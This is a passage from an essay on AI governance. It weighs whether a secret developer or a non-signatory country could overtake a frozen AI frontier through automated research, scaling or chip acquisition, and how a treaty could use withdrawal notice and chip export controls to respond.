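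Today's AI agents may be more useful to a secret developer than their failures at open-ended projects suggest. Agents do best when each attempt gets a quick score, and much of the work of making training more efficient can be scored by how much error remains after a fixed amount of compute. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI development much, but that judgement looks less secure now. They propose stopping development before models become that capable, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive.

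Even an unlimited number of automated researchers would have to run on the same limited supply of chips as their experiments. If progress resembled the min(A, T) formula, new algorithms would soon stop helping without more compute. Scher notes that studies of automated research disagree about how severe this bottleneck is, and that no public evidence settles it. This may be the most important unknown for a secret developer, because a capable AI model would relieve the shortage of experts but not of chips.

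### If existing methods only need more chips

It may also be possible to go beyond today's frontier without new ideas. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in the best models to scale. If public methods keep working in larger training runs, an outsider with enough chips could pass a frozen frontier by scaling them up.

Even with 10,000 H100s, a training run ten times the size of GPT-5's would take about five years, and with 16 it would never finish. The danger would therefore come from a large country outside the agreement that could buy far more chips and had no need to hide them.

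In a 2026 proposal for an agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit training, Finke plans for the possibility that a non-signatory that was once far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. Finke assumes this would bring it roughly level with the leading signatories. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that signatories be able to withdraw at four months' notice and resume development in time to stay ahead.

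Chips alone probably wouldn't bring a newcomer level with the leading developers, though assuming they would is a cautious basis for planning. Meta had one of the largest clusters and years of experience when it released Llama 4, which still fell short of the leading models. A country without an established AI industry would also need to attract skilled staff, and couldn't count on doing so in four months. However, it could use all the methods published before the freeze and would have no deadline.

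Chips are also easier to withhold than published knowledge. Scher and colleagues note that a few companies produce nearly all advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Their draft agreement would deny both to countries outside it. If a country continued its project anyway, it would face sanctions and ultimately action to disrupt the project.
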